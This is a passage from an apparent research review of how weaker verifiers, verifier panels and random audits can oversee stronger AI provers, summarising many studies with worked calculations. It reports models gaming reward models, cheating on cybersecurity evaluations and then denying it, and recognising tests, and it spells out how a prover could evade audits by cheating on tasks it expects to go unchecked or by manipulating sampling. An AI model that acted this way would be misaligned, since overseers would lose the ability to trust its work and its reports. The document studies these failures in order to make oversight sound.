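Kohli's and Weaver's results differ partly because Weaver's verifiers varied more in accuracy. Each of Kohli's nine models was correct on 64% to 72% of items, so there was little to gain by giving some more weight than others. On some tasks, Weaver's verifiers ranged from very good to useless, and weighting helps most when verifiers differ that much.

The baselines also differ. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, whereas most of Weaver's reported gains are over the prover's first answer, its most common answer or a plain average. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared Weaver with the best single verifier, the gain was at most 8.5 points. The gain shrank as they added verifiers, and they attribute this to shared errors on hard questions.

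Choosing among many answers is also easier than judging one. Suppose a question is so confusing that every verifier scores every answer to it 20 points too high. The order of the answers stays the same, so a selector still picks the same one, but a verifier that has to accept or reject a single answer will accept many more wrong ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) formalizes this point. Only errors that vary between answers to a question can change which one is selected, because an error common to all of them cancels out. A selector also needs to find only one correct answer out of 100. An overseer who receives a single piece of work from a prover has neither advantage.

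Selection does not always produce gains as large as Weaver's. Afrin and Shihab used panels of up to five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a very small prover gave to school mathematics problems. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did on average, and no weighting rule clearly beat the plain average. The prover solved only 3% of the problems in a single attempt, so there were few correct answers to find.

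### When the prover finds a shared error

A panel's error rate on ordinary work is a poor guide to how it will do against an adaptive prover, which needs only one type of error that every member accepts. Suppose 10% of ordinary wrong solutions contain only errors that no verifier can detect, and each verifier also accepts one in nine of the other wrong solutions, at random and independently of the rest of the panel. Each verifier then accepts 20% of wrong work, and a panel of three that rejects whatever any member rejects would accept about 10.1%. A prover that learned to make only the undetectable errors would get all of its wrong work accepted, and adding more verifiers that miss the same errors would not lower that rate.

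Against a prover that merely selects its best-scoring answer, a panel does offer some protection. Afrin and Shihab bound the amount by which a panel's average score overstates the quality of the best-scoring of K answers. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and leaving out errors common to all answers, the expected overstatement is at most:

√(2σ² ln K / n)

Here σ² is the variance of one verifier's scoring errors, and n is the effective number of verifiers. The bound is the same for one verifier scoring 100 answers as for a panel with n = 2.18 scoring about 23,000, since 100²·¹⁸ ≈ 23,000. A panel therefore lets an overseer tolerate more optimisation, though far less than nine independent verifiers would, since they would reach the same bound at 10¹⁸ answers. The bound assumes that the distribution of errors stays within known limits during the search. Training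 a prover against the panel can break that assumption by making shared errors more common.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) ran an early test of panels under both selection and training. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then built five reward models from each. Each panel contained five reward models, built either on five different language models or all on the same one.

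Panels of reward models did better than single reward models, and panels built on several language models did better still. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model judging the results, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the prover's ordinary output 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for a panel built on one language model and 90% for a panel built on five. During training, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the prover's reward kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with the more varied panels.

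But all the reward models shared some preferences, and the prover learned to exploit them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with only 8% of the preferred answers in the training data. Training a summarizer for quality doubled the length of its summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, which presumably left less for the verifiers to penalize. Using the lowest score on the panel, the closest equivalent to the reject-if-any rule, worked worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

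These reward models had the same architecture and similar training data, so a more diverse panel might have held up better. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) later tested such a panel. The prover, Qwen3-4B, trained on school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average of its own verdict and those of models from three other families. The reward was steadier than with a single verifier, but after long training it kept rising while accuracy fell. The prover had learned patterns of empty reasoning that most of the verifiers endorsed. The verifiers were about as large as the prover or larger, so this failure did not require a prover stronger than its verifiers.

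Shared errors can also make verifiers reject correct answers, and training on their verdicts teaches models to withhold similar answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions or admit they did not know. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the models had answered correctly. A strict majority vote of five verifiers rejected 10 or 11 of these answers. After training, the models were tested on new questions and refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

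Strictness accounts for some of this. When Yue and Vance added random rejections to a true answer key so that the models refused equally often overall, the models still gave up 19% and 50% of the former capitals. The panel made the losses worse because its members often rejected the same correct answers. When one of four verifiers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases.

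### Do better models make the same mistakes?

The outlook for panels depends on whether errors become more alike as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time both answer correctly on at least 80% of questions, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel and colleagues instead calculate:

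similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the level of agreement between two independent models with the same accuracies. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two large sets of multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

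Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this trend. When the key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong and verifiers' real errors are independent. Verifiers that the key marks wrong 8% of the time would show an error correlation of about 0.32, while verifiers marked wrong 34% of the time would show only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among small models, but this calculation suggests that strong models are much more sensitive. However, the correlation they measured among strong models was 0.56, so faulty labels at this rate would not explain all of it.

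Forecasting avoids mislabelled answers because real events determine which answers are correct. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Surprising events mislead forecasters in general, but that applies to people as well as models.

Verifiers are also more lenient towards models that make similar mistakes to their own. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). All nine verifiers gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues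 controlled for accuracy. These results are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to others without also changing its ability.

If the trend continues, a panel will add less to the tolerable capability ratio as models improve. Each member will be more accurate, but if the error correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.56, the ceiling on the effective number falls from 5 to below 2. A panel's gain in Elo points would then shrink with each generation, not stay constant as the earlier calculation assumed. Hossain and colleagues' figures suggest keeping some weaker or otherwise unusual models on the panel, because they share fewer errors with a strong prover. But these models may accept the prover's wrong answers for other reasons, as most of the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did. None of the panel studies tested the same panel against provers of increasing strength,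 so how fast the benefit fades is unknown.

Verifiers that seem diverse can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 703 pairs of models and found that they failed together just as often whether their answers were close in meaning or far apart. A measure of how differently their texts compress predicted shared failures better.

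Votes alone cannot show whether a panel's members share an error. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. If every verifier overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if they had correctly rated a better answer. The members agree equally well in both cases, so only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish them.

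## What can random checks against trusted answers guarantee?

A trusted answer from outside a panel can reveal an error that all the panel's members share. Such answers are usually hard to obtain, so an overseer can get them for only a small share of the prover's work. If the overseer picks that share at random, a few hundred trusted answers can support claims about all of the work, however capable the prover is.

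Random checks do little to stop a verifier from accepting wrong solutions. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of the wrong solutions by Qwen3-32B. Checking a random 10% of accepted solutions against the right answers would lower that rate only to about 75%. The checks are more useful for measuring how often accepted work is wrong, removing the prover's incentive to cheat, and finding errors in work too long to read.

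### Measuring the error rate

Suppose an overseer checks n randomly chosen accepted outputs and finds no errors. If a share p of all accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 1%, that is about 4.9%, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, if the check finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If 3 of the 300 outputs are wrong, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

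This calculation doesn't use the prover's ability. The sample comes from work that passed the verifier, so it includes work that fooled the verifier in proportion to how common such work is. But if the prover or the mix of tasks changes, the bound no longer holds and the overseer needs a new sample.

The bound does little to rule out rare, serious errors. An error rate just under 1% means nearly 10,000 wrong outputs in a million. If one output in 100,000 contained such an error, like a major security hole, 300 checks would include one of those outputs only 0.3% of the time. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 300,000 clean checks. If the worst possible error costs $10 million, a 1% bound allows an expected loss of up to $100,000 per output.

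A clean sample of 300 checks also doesn't show that the verifier is any good, because a prover that is right 99.9% of the time would probably pass them even if the verifier accepted everything. To bound the false acceptance rate at 1%, the overseer needs to see the verifier reject 300 wrong outputs and accept none. Finding that many wrong outputs takes more trusted labels as the prover improves, from about 3,000 if it is wrong 10% of the time to about 30,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

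### Making trusted labels go further

A verifier that is cheap to run can judge every output, and a few trusted labels can then correct its bias. Suppose it marks 94% of 100,000 outputs as correct. On 1,000 outputs with trusted labels, it marks 93% as correct, but only 89% are. The verifier overestimates accuracy by 4 points, so the overseer subtracts 4 points from 94% and estimates the prover's accuracy at 90%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

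Combining a verifier's verdicts with n trusted labels can, at best, make those labels as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the trusted labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the verifier's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the prover's answers. In that case, the verifier can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half, however many outputs it judges.

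An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose the prover and the verifier are each right 90% of the time, and the verifier's mistakes are evenly split between false acceptances and false rejections. The trusted labels have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the verifier's errors have a variance of 0.10. Estimating those errors to correct the verifier therefore takes slightly more labels than measuring the prover directly. The overseer can still benefit from the verdicts by giving them less weight, but 1,000 labels combined with the verdicts are only as precise as about 1,250 labels alone.

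A better verifier raises the limit. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the prover, the limit is 2/ε, so a verifier that makes a tenth as many mistakes could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 20. The theorem also assumes that judging the task is about as hard as doing it, so it doesn't cover tasks like factoring.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B.

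Relying on the verifier alone can be much worse. Suppose the verifier grades several provers on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and each prover correctly answers every question that the verifier does. A prover then loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the verifier got wrong, so the best prover receives the lowest score.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between cheap verdicts and trusted labels. Let c be the cost of a verdict as a fraction of the cost of a label, e the verifier's error rate, and v the variance of the trusted labels. The best share of outputs to label is:

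√(c × e / (v − e))

If e is at least v/(1 + c), the overseer should label everything and ignore the verifier. Suppose a label costs 100 times as much as a verdict, the prover is right 80% of the time (v = 0.16) and the verifier is wrong 8% of the time (e = 0.08). The overseer should then label 10% of the answers, which gives the same precision for about 60% of what trusted labels alone would cost. If the prover becomes right more than about 91% of the time and the verifier's error rate stays at 8%, e passes the threshold and the overseer should stop using the verifier.

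A refined version collects more trusted labels where the verifier is unsure. In an experiment that estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's in Chatbot Arena comparisons, it needed about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision. But the "trusted" labels were majority verdicts from repeated runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the verifier was a small model trained to predict those labels, which is easier than predicting the truth.

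An adaptive prover could exploit this refinement by making its errors where the verifier is confident and labels are rare. The estimate would still be right on average, because a label with a 1% chance of being collected counts 100 times, but a few of these heavily weighted labels would dominate it. Setting a minimum audit rate for every output limits this problem by capping the weight of each label.

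### When cheating stops paying

Let g be what the prover gains from an undetected wrong answer and P what it loses from a detected one, both compared with declining to answer. If the overseer audits each answer with probability q, a wrong answer earns on average:

(1 − q)g − qP

This is negative when q is greater than g/(g + P). With g = 1 and P = 9, the prover expects to lose by cheating if the overseer audits more than 10% of answers. Raising P to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%. The prover's skill at fooling the verifier doesn't affect the threshold, because the formula assumes that the verifier accepts every unaudited wrong answer.

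Withdrawing the reward may not be enough to deter wrong answers. Under Yue and Vance's scoring, a prover that gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know" would gain half a point if undetected and lose half a point if detected, so the overseer would have to audit more than half of its answers. Scoring a detected wrong answer at −4 instead of 0 would lower the threshold to 10%.

These penalties also fall on honest mistakes. With g = 1, P = 9 and an audit rate of 20%, a wrong answer loses 1 point on average. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a prover that is less than 50% sure does better by declining to answer. The overseer gets fewer wrong answers but also loses some correct ones.

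The required audit rate can still depend on the prover's capability, because a very capable prover might gain far more from one undetected error (a larger g), for instance by inserting code that gives it control of the audit system. With g = 1,000 and P = 9, the overseer would have to audit more than 99% of answers.

### Is the trusted answer right?

If the trusted labels catch only half of the errors, 300 clean checks bound the error rate at 2% instead of 1%, and the audit threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. If they never catch a certain type of error, the audit neither bounds the rate of that error nor deters it.

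Many labels that researchers call ground truth come partly from models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 folders of code in one test suite, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

A panel of models cannot safely replace ground truth either. Kohli found that all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Human labels also need checking. Huang and colleagues found that a model detected critical errors that expert graders had missed.

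### Does a penalty change the prover's behaviour?

The deterrence condition assumes that the prover responds to gains and losses. A language model receives neither in ordinary use, so a penalty can change its behavior only through training.

Rules alone don't prevent cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. When asked, they admitted cheating less than half the time, so asking models whether they cheated is a poor substitute for an audit. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and AISI attributes the differences between models to how developers trained them.

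Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns more on average, so a large enough expected penalty should in principle discourage cheating, but rare heavy penalties are harder to learn from than frequent moderate ones. At an audit rate of 10% with P = 9, a prover that always cheats goes uncaught 9 times on average before its first penalty. At a rate of 1% with P = 99, it goes uncaught 99 times. Cheating gains nothing on average under either scheme, but the variance of the reward is 11 times as high under the second, so the prover needs about 11 times as many attempts to learn that there is no gain.

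Penalising models for cheating can also teach them to cheat more cleverly, as Christiano and Wiblin (2026) warn in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. This is a serious problem when a weak verifier judges what counts as cheating. If answers are checked against ground truth instead, a wrong answer fails however convincing it is, so the prover would have to predict which answers will be checked or corrupt the trusted answers.

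The closest evidence on sparse audits comes from Kenton and colleagues' experiment, in which the answer key decided either every reward or none. When the weak verifier decided every reward instead, the prover learned to exploit it. A more direct test would have the key decide 1% or 10% of rewards, as it might for an overseer with few labels.

### Can the prover see the check coming?

An overseer can plant questions with known answers among the real work, or check a random sample of the work after the prover submits it. Planting questions requires fewer trusted answers, because each one can be reused many times. But a prover that recognises the planted questions can answer them honestly and cheat on the rest.

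Models are getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models more easily spot inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues from pre-release tests of models that oversight in general is getting harder. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

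Suspecting a test helps a cheating prover only if its suspicion distinguishes tests from real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behaviour both in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations during real use of OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases but only 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

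This could make an audit much weaker, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10% of questions are planted, and the prover suspects 80% of the planted questions and 10% of the real ones. If it cheats only on questions it does not suspect, 2.4% of those are planted. Deterring it then takes a penalty of about 40 times the gain from cheating, compared with 9 times if it could not tell planted questions from real ones.

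Nothing in the study suggests that the models were cheating in this way. They respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Some seem to have misunderstood what the test measured. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A recognisable test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. It may still help to rank models, since OpenAI notes that those with higher test scores also tended to do better in real use.

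If the overseer waits until the prover has answered before choosing which real questions to audit, the prover can't recognize them in advance. But if the overseer skips questions that take too long to settle, a prover that learns this can cheat on them without risk of being audited. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that its models may understand how it monitors them better than researchers believe.

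### Fixing the work before drawing the sample

The prover must also be unable to change its work after the draw, or it could repair only the parts that the overseer is about to inspect. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, enforce this order in a system for checking that a company really ran the language model its customer asked for:

1. The company runs the model and divides the calculation into chunks. For Llama-2-70B, there are 163.
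2. It publishes cryptographic commitments to the numbers that pass between chunks. A commitment is a short code that fixes a value, so the company cannot change the value later without detection.
3. A random number from outside the company then selects some of the chunks.
4. The company proves that it calculated those chunks correctly. It also proves the first and last chunks, which connect the calculation to the customer's prompt and the published answer.

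The random number that selects the sample has to come from outside the company being checked. If a formula derives the sample from the commitments, a cheating company can change a fake value slightly, see which chunks the formula selects, and repeat until the sample misses the fake. Lim and Yong carried out this attack on GPT-2, a small early language model, at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. Even if each sample had a 95% chance of catching the fake, the company would need only 20 attempts on average, which would take a quarter of a second.

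The company could gain the same advantage by registering many versions and choosing one after the draw. It could also refuse to respond when the draw is unfavourable, so the overseer needs a rule that doesn't count refusals as passes.

These proofs show which calculation produced an answer, not whether the answer is true. But ordinary audits can use the same order, with the prover committing to a long report and all its supporting calculations before the overseer randomly selects passages to check.

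### One bad step in a long piece of work

Checking random parts works well when errors are widespread. If 1% of the parts are bad, a random sample of 300 parts has a 95% chance of including at least one bad part, however long the work is. But if only one part is bad, the chance that 300 checks find it is 300/N, where N is the number of parts. That is 3% for 10,000 parts and 0.3% for 100,000. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the overseer must check 95% of the work.

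In their Llama-2-70B run, Lim and Yong sampled 3 of the 161 chunks other than the first and last. A sample of that size would find a single bad chunk 1.9% of the time, and a sample of 20 would find it 12% of the time. If the company repeated the same fault in every run, a 95% chance of finding it would require 160 independent audits of three chunks each.

A cheating prover has good reason to cheat in only one place, because a single false line can invalidate a whole mathematical proof and a single altered condition can open a security hole in a large program.

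### How a proof can spread an error everywhere

Complexity theorists found a way around this problem in 1992. A prover can rewrite any mathematical proof, or the record of any computation, as a probabilistically checkable proof, which a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen places. Like the interactive proofs discussed earlier, these proofs let a weak verifier check a much stronger prover. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, quote an example from Quanta magazine in which a million computer scientists have dinner and want to check the bill.

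The bill's running totals show the main idea in simplified form. Each total should equal the previous total plus the next price. To let the diners check this, the restaurant finds two polynomials. T gives the running total at each line of the bill, and A gives the price. It then publishes their values at 100 million points, although the bill has only a million lines. (The arithmetic is modulo a large prime number, which keeps the values from becoming enormous.)

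If every addition is right, T(x) − T(x − 1) = A(x) at every point in the table, including those that aren't lines of the bill. If even one addition is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials of degree less than a million. Two such polynomials agree at fewer than a million points, so they differ at more than 99% of the table. A diner who tests the equation at one random point therefore has a more than 99% chance of catching the mistake, and testing a second random point reduces the chance of missing it to less than 1 in 10,000.

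A real protocol must also check that the table contains the values of suitable polynomials and that they match the original bill. It must fix the table's contents before the diner chooses a point.

Ordinary prose has no such encoding, because the steps of a prose argument don't follow exact rules. The equation works because each addition has only one correct result, but no equation determines whether three studies are enough to show that a drug is safe. An essay's letters could be encoded so that changing one letter affected most of the code. This would protect the essay from copying errors, but a false sentence would have just as valid an encoding as a true one.

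The encoding also takes the prover a lot of computation. Woodcock and colleagues concluded that this had largely limited practical systems to small calculations. Lim and Yong handle a much larger one, the Llama-2-70B calculation, by leaving most of it unproved. They prove five chunks in about 21 minutes. They don't apply an error-spreading code to the whole calculation, so a single bad chunk remains easy to miss.

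### When only the prover can do the task

Trusted answers can be obtainable even when they are slow and expensive. Pandit and colleagues' annotators took an average of 90 minutes per solution in the first round of grading, so 300 labels at that rate would take 450 hours. But if nobody except the prover can solve the task or check the answer, trusted labels are unavailable at any price. A weak verifier cannot make up for having no labels, since it can at best double the value of the labels an overseer already has.

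Guarantees from random checks cover only the tasks that the overseer can audit. Suppose trusted answers are available for 80% of tasks, and 300 random checks on those tasks find no errors. The error rate across all tasks could still be almost 21%, because every answer in the other 20% could be wrong. As provers become more capable and people give them harder work, the share of tasks without trusted answers is likely to grow.

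Random sampling gives no support for assuming that a prover that is honest on tasks with trusted answers will be honest on the rest, because the other tasks could not have been sampled. An adaptive prover may also be able to tell which tasks people can check.

Sometimes the trusted answer only becomes available later. A prover can commit to a forecast today, and the overseer can score it after the event, even if no person could have made the forecast. The same arithmetic then applies. This is practical for forecasts that resolve within a month, but it does not help someone who must decide today whether to approve a treatment whose harms would take ten years to appear.

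## Does retraining the verifier keep it from being fooled?

Trusted answers can help repair a verifier as well as measure how often it fails. An overseer can retrain the verifier on wrong work it accepted, let the prover adapt, and repeat the cycle. In most experiments, the first few cycles made the verifier harder to fool. But provers often found new weaknesses, and training against one kind of attack sometimes did little to protect against another.

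### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues turned this cycle into a game. One large model plays both provers. Depending on its prompt, it is either "helpful" and should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky" and should write wrong ones that do. The verifier is usually a much smaller model that gives each solution a score. All the problems are grade-school mathematics with known answers, and the prover and verifier train on separate halves of them. Each round has four steps:

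1. The researchers assemble a mixture of solutions, half correct and half wrong. In the first round, the untrained prover writes all of them. In later rounds, the mixture also includes solutions by the provers from every earlier round, in equal shares.
2. The verifier starts from its initial weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover starts from its initial weights and trains against the new verifier, which stays fixed.
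4. The new prover's solutions join the mixture for the next round.

The verifier trains on the same number of solutions per problem in every round, and both models start afresh each time. Only the choice of examples can therefore make a later verifier better than an earlier one.

In step 2, the verifier compares two solutions to the same problem. If the correct one scores V₁ and the wrong one V₂, the main part of its loss is:

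−log σ(V₁ − V₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.05 if the correct solution scores 3 points higher. A second, smaller term keeps the scores close to zero.

In step 3, the prover writes several solutions to each problem. Let d be the difference between a solution's score and the average score of that group. The reward is:

- d, if d is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one)
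- −d, if d is positive and the solution does not fit the role
- −1, if d is zero or negative

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues also analysed an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then gives its best response. They proved that the verifier and helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they are part of an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The main idea is that if the verifier gave a wrong solution any credit, the sneaky prover could earn more by submitting it, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

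This argument holds only if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and so never misses a wrong solution that would fool the verifier. A language model trained for a few thousand steps may well miss such a solution. Training can then stabilize while the verifier still has weaknesses, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

The theorem also assumes that solutions that fit the prover's role always earn more than those that don't. The reward above violates this assumption. A helpful prover loses 1 point for a correct solution with a below-average score, but only 0.2 for a wrong solution that scores 0.2 above average. Kirchner and colleagues used this reward anyway because it worked better in practice.

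The proof's most important assumption for a weak verifier is that some available verifier makes no mistakes. The proof sets no limit on the verifier's ability, so it cannot establish how much weaker than the prover a verifier may be.

### Results by verifier size

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, which provided the earliest direct evidence on how large a capability gap between prover and verifier is tolerable. Training went much the same way for verifiers with between 1/1,000 and about 1/63 of the prover's pretraining compute. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find convincing wrong solutions.

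To test the verifiers further, they trained new provers that played only the sneaky role, using three rewards. The first was the reward described above. The second was the verifier's score for any wrong solution and a fixed penalty for any correct one. The third was the verifier's score, whether the solution was right or wrong.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Capability ratio | Result |
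|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | Training was unstable and produced a weak prover |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 (counting from 0) |
| 1/100 | 100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round |
| 1 | 1 | More rounds did not make the verifier more robust |

The smallest verifier may have been too weak to check the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could more easily simulate the mistakes of the verifier its own size, because the two models were so similar. They also say that poor training settings could explain both failures. They had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one verifier size, 1/1,000 of the prover's.

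Larger verifiers were harder to exploit in the attack tests, so the failure at equal size does not mean that weaker verifiers are safer. Verifiers in the middle of the size range benefited most from further rounds. A variant in which the prover earned only the verifier's score in every round showed a similar pattern. The verifiers that gained most had between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's compute.

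### What a failed attack leaves open

These results do not give a tolerable ratio in the full sense, because they set no limits on false acceptance and false rejection. The first two kinds of attack counted as successful when at least 95% of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong and its solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attack could therefore fail even if its solutions scored almost as high. Suppose correct and wrong solutions have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the average for wrong solutions is half a standard deviation lower. This attack would fail, but a passing score that accepts 90% of the correct solutions would also accept 78% of the wrong ones.

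The errors that got past the verifier also became subtler. In an early round, one convincing wrong solution to a problem about lemonade sales rambled about why someone might sell lemonade. By round 3, a solution to a problem about painting rooms was almost entirely correct. It correctly added up 1,150 square feet and divided by the 400 that a gallon covers, but gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three.

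A verifier can also appear to improve by learning the sneaky prover's style. Most of the sneaky prover's solutions are wrong, so if they look different from the helpful prover's, the verifier can score well in training without checking any mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell the two provers apart. It did so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but little better than chance in the last. When they used the second reward for the whole game, the provers stayed easy to distinguish, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

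The experiment covered only grade-school mathematics, where solutions are short and leave few places to hide an error. Every problem had a known answer, and none of the three attacks used the verifier's weights.

### Separating solving from explaining

The game made the honest prover's solutions easier for people to judge within 45 seconds, but the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

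*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, tries to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver first trains only to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check and must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. The verifier trains on these translations and on those of a sneaky translator that argues for wrong answers.

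Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% of the time with its translator. Their version of the original game produced a prover that was right only 22.3% of the time.

The close match between 57.0% and 56.9% is to be expected, because the translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. There is less evidence on the more important question of whether the translations are easier to check. They became shorter and better structured, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and they saw little improvement in the translations' clarity when they used a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier.

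They also point out that the prover in their version of the original game could not reason before writing its solution. This could explain much of its low score, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the tax comes from combining the two tasks.

### Retraining reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As the panel experiments showed, the scores can keep rising after the answers start to get worse.

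Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this process four times. The prover had 410 million parameters and the reward model had 70 or 160 million, making the prover about 6 or 2.6 times as large. They used a model with 7 billion parameters in place of the human judges. In each round, this model compared new answers from the latest prover, and the researchers trained a new reward model on its choices.

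After one round, the stand-in judge gave very poor ratings to a prover that had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, this no longer happened in the variants that restarted the prover each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the reward and the judge's ratings remained in every variant.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad work and retrained the target from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary chatbot training against the improved reward model could continue for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours,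 three times as many as standard training.

Before retraining, the attacker, with 8 billion parameters, fooled reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters in 79–100% of the cases that people checked. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, and the 340-billion model gave high scores to answers without punctuation. A low capability ratio therefore doesn't protect a verifier from an adaptive prover if the verifier has never trained on such answers.

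### How often does a verifier need retraining?

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot control, reports that a one-time correction stops holding after the next round of training. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) observed this in an experiment, where a fixed verifier's error rate rose as the prover improved. When the two trained together, the error rate fell and the prover did better on all five benchmarks.

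A verifier needs more rounds of retraining when the gap between it and the prover is larger. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute withstood the tested attacks after one extra round, but one with 1/1,000 needed about four.

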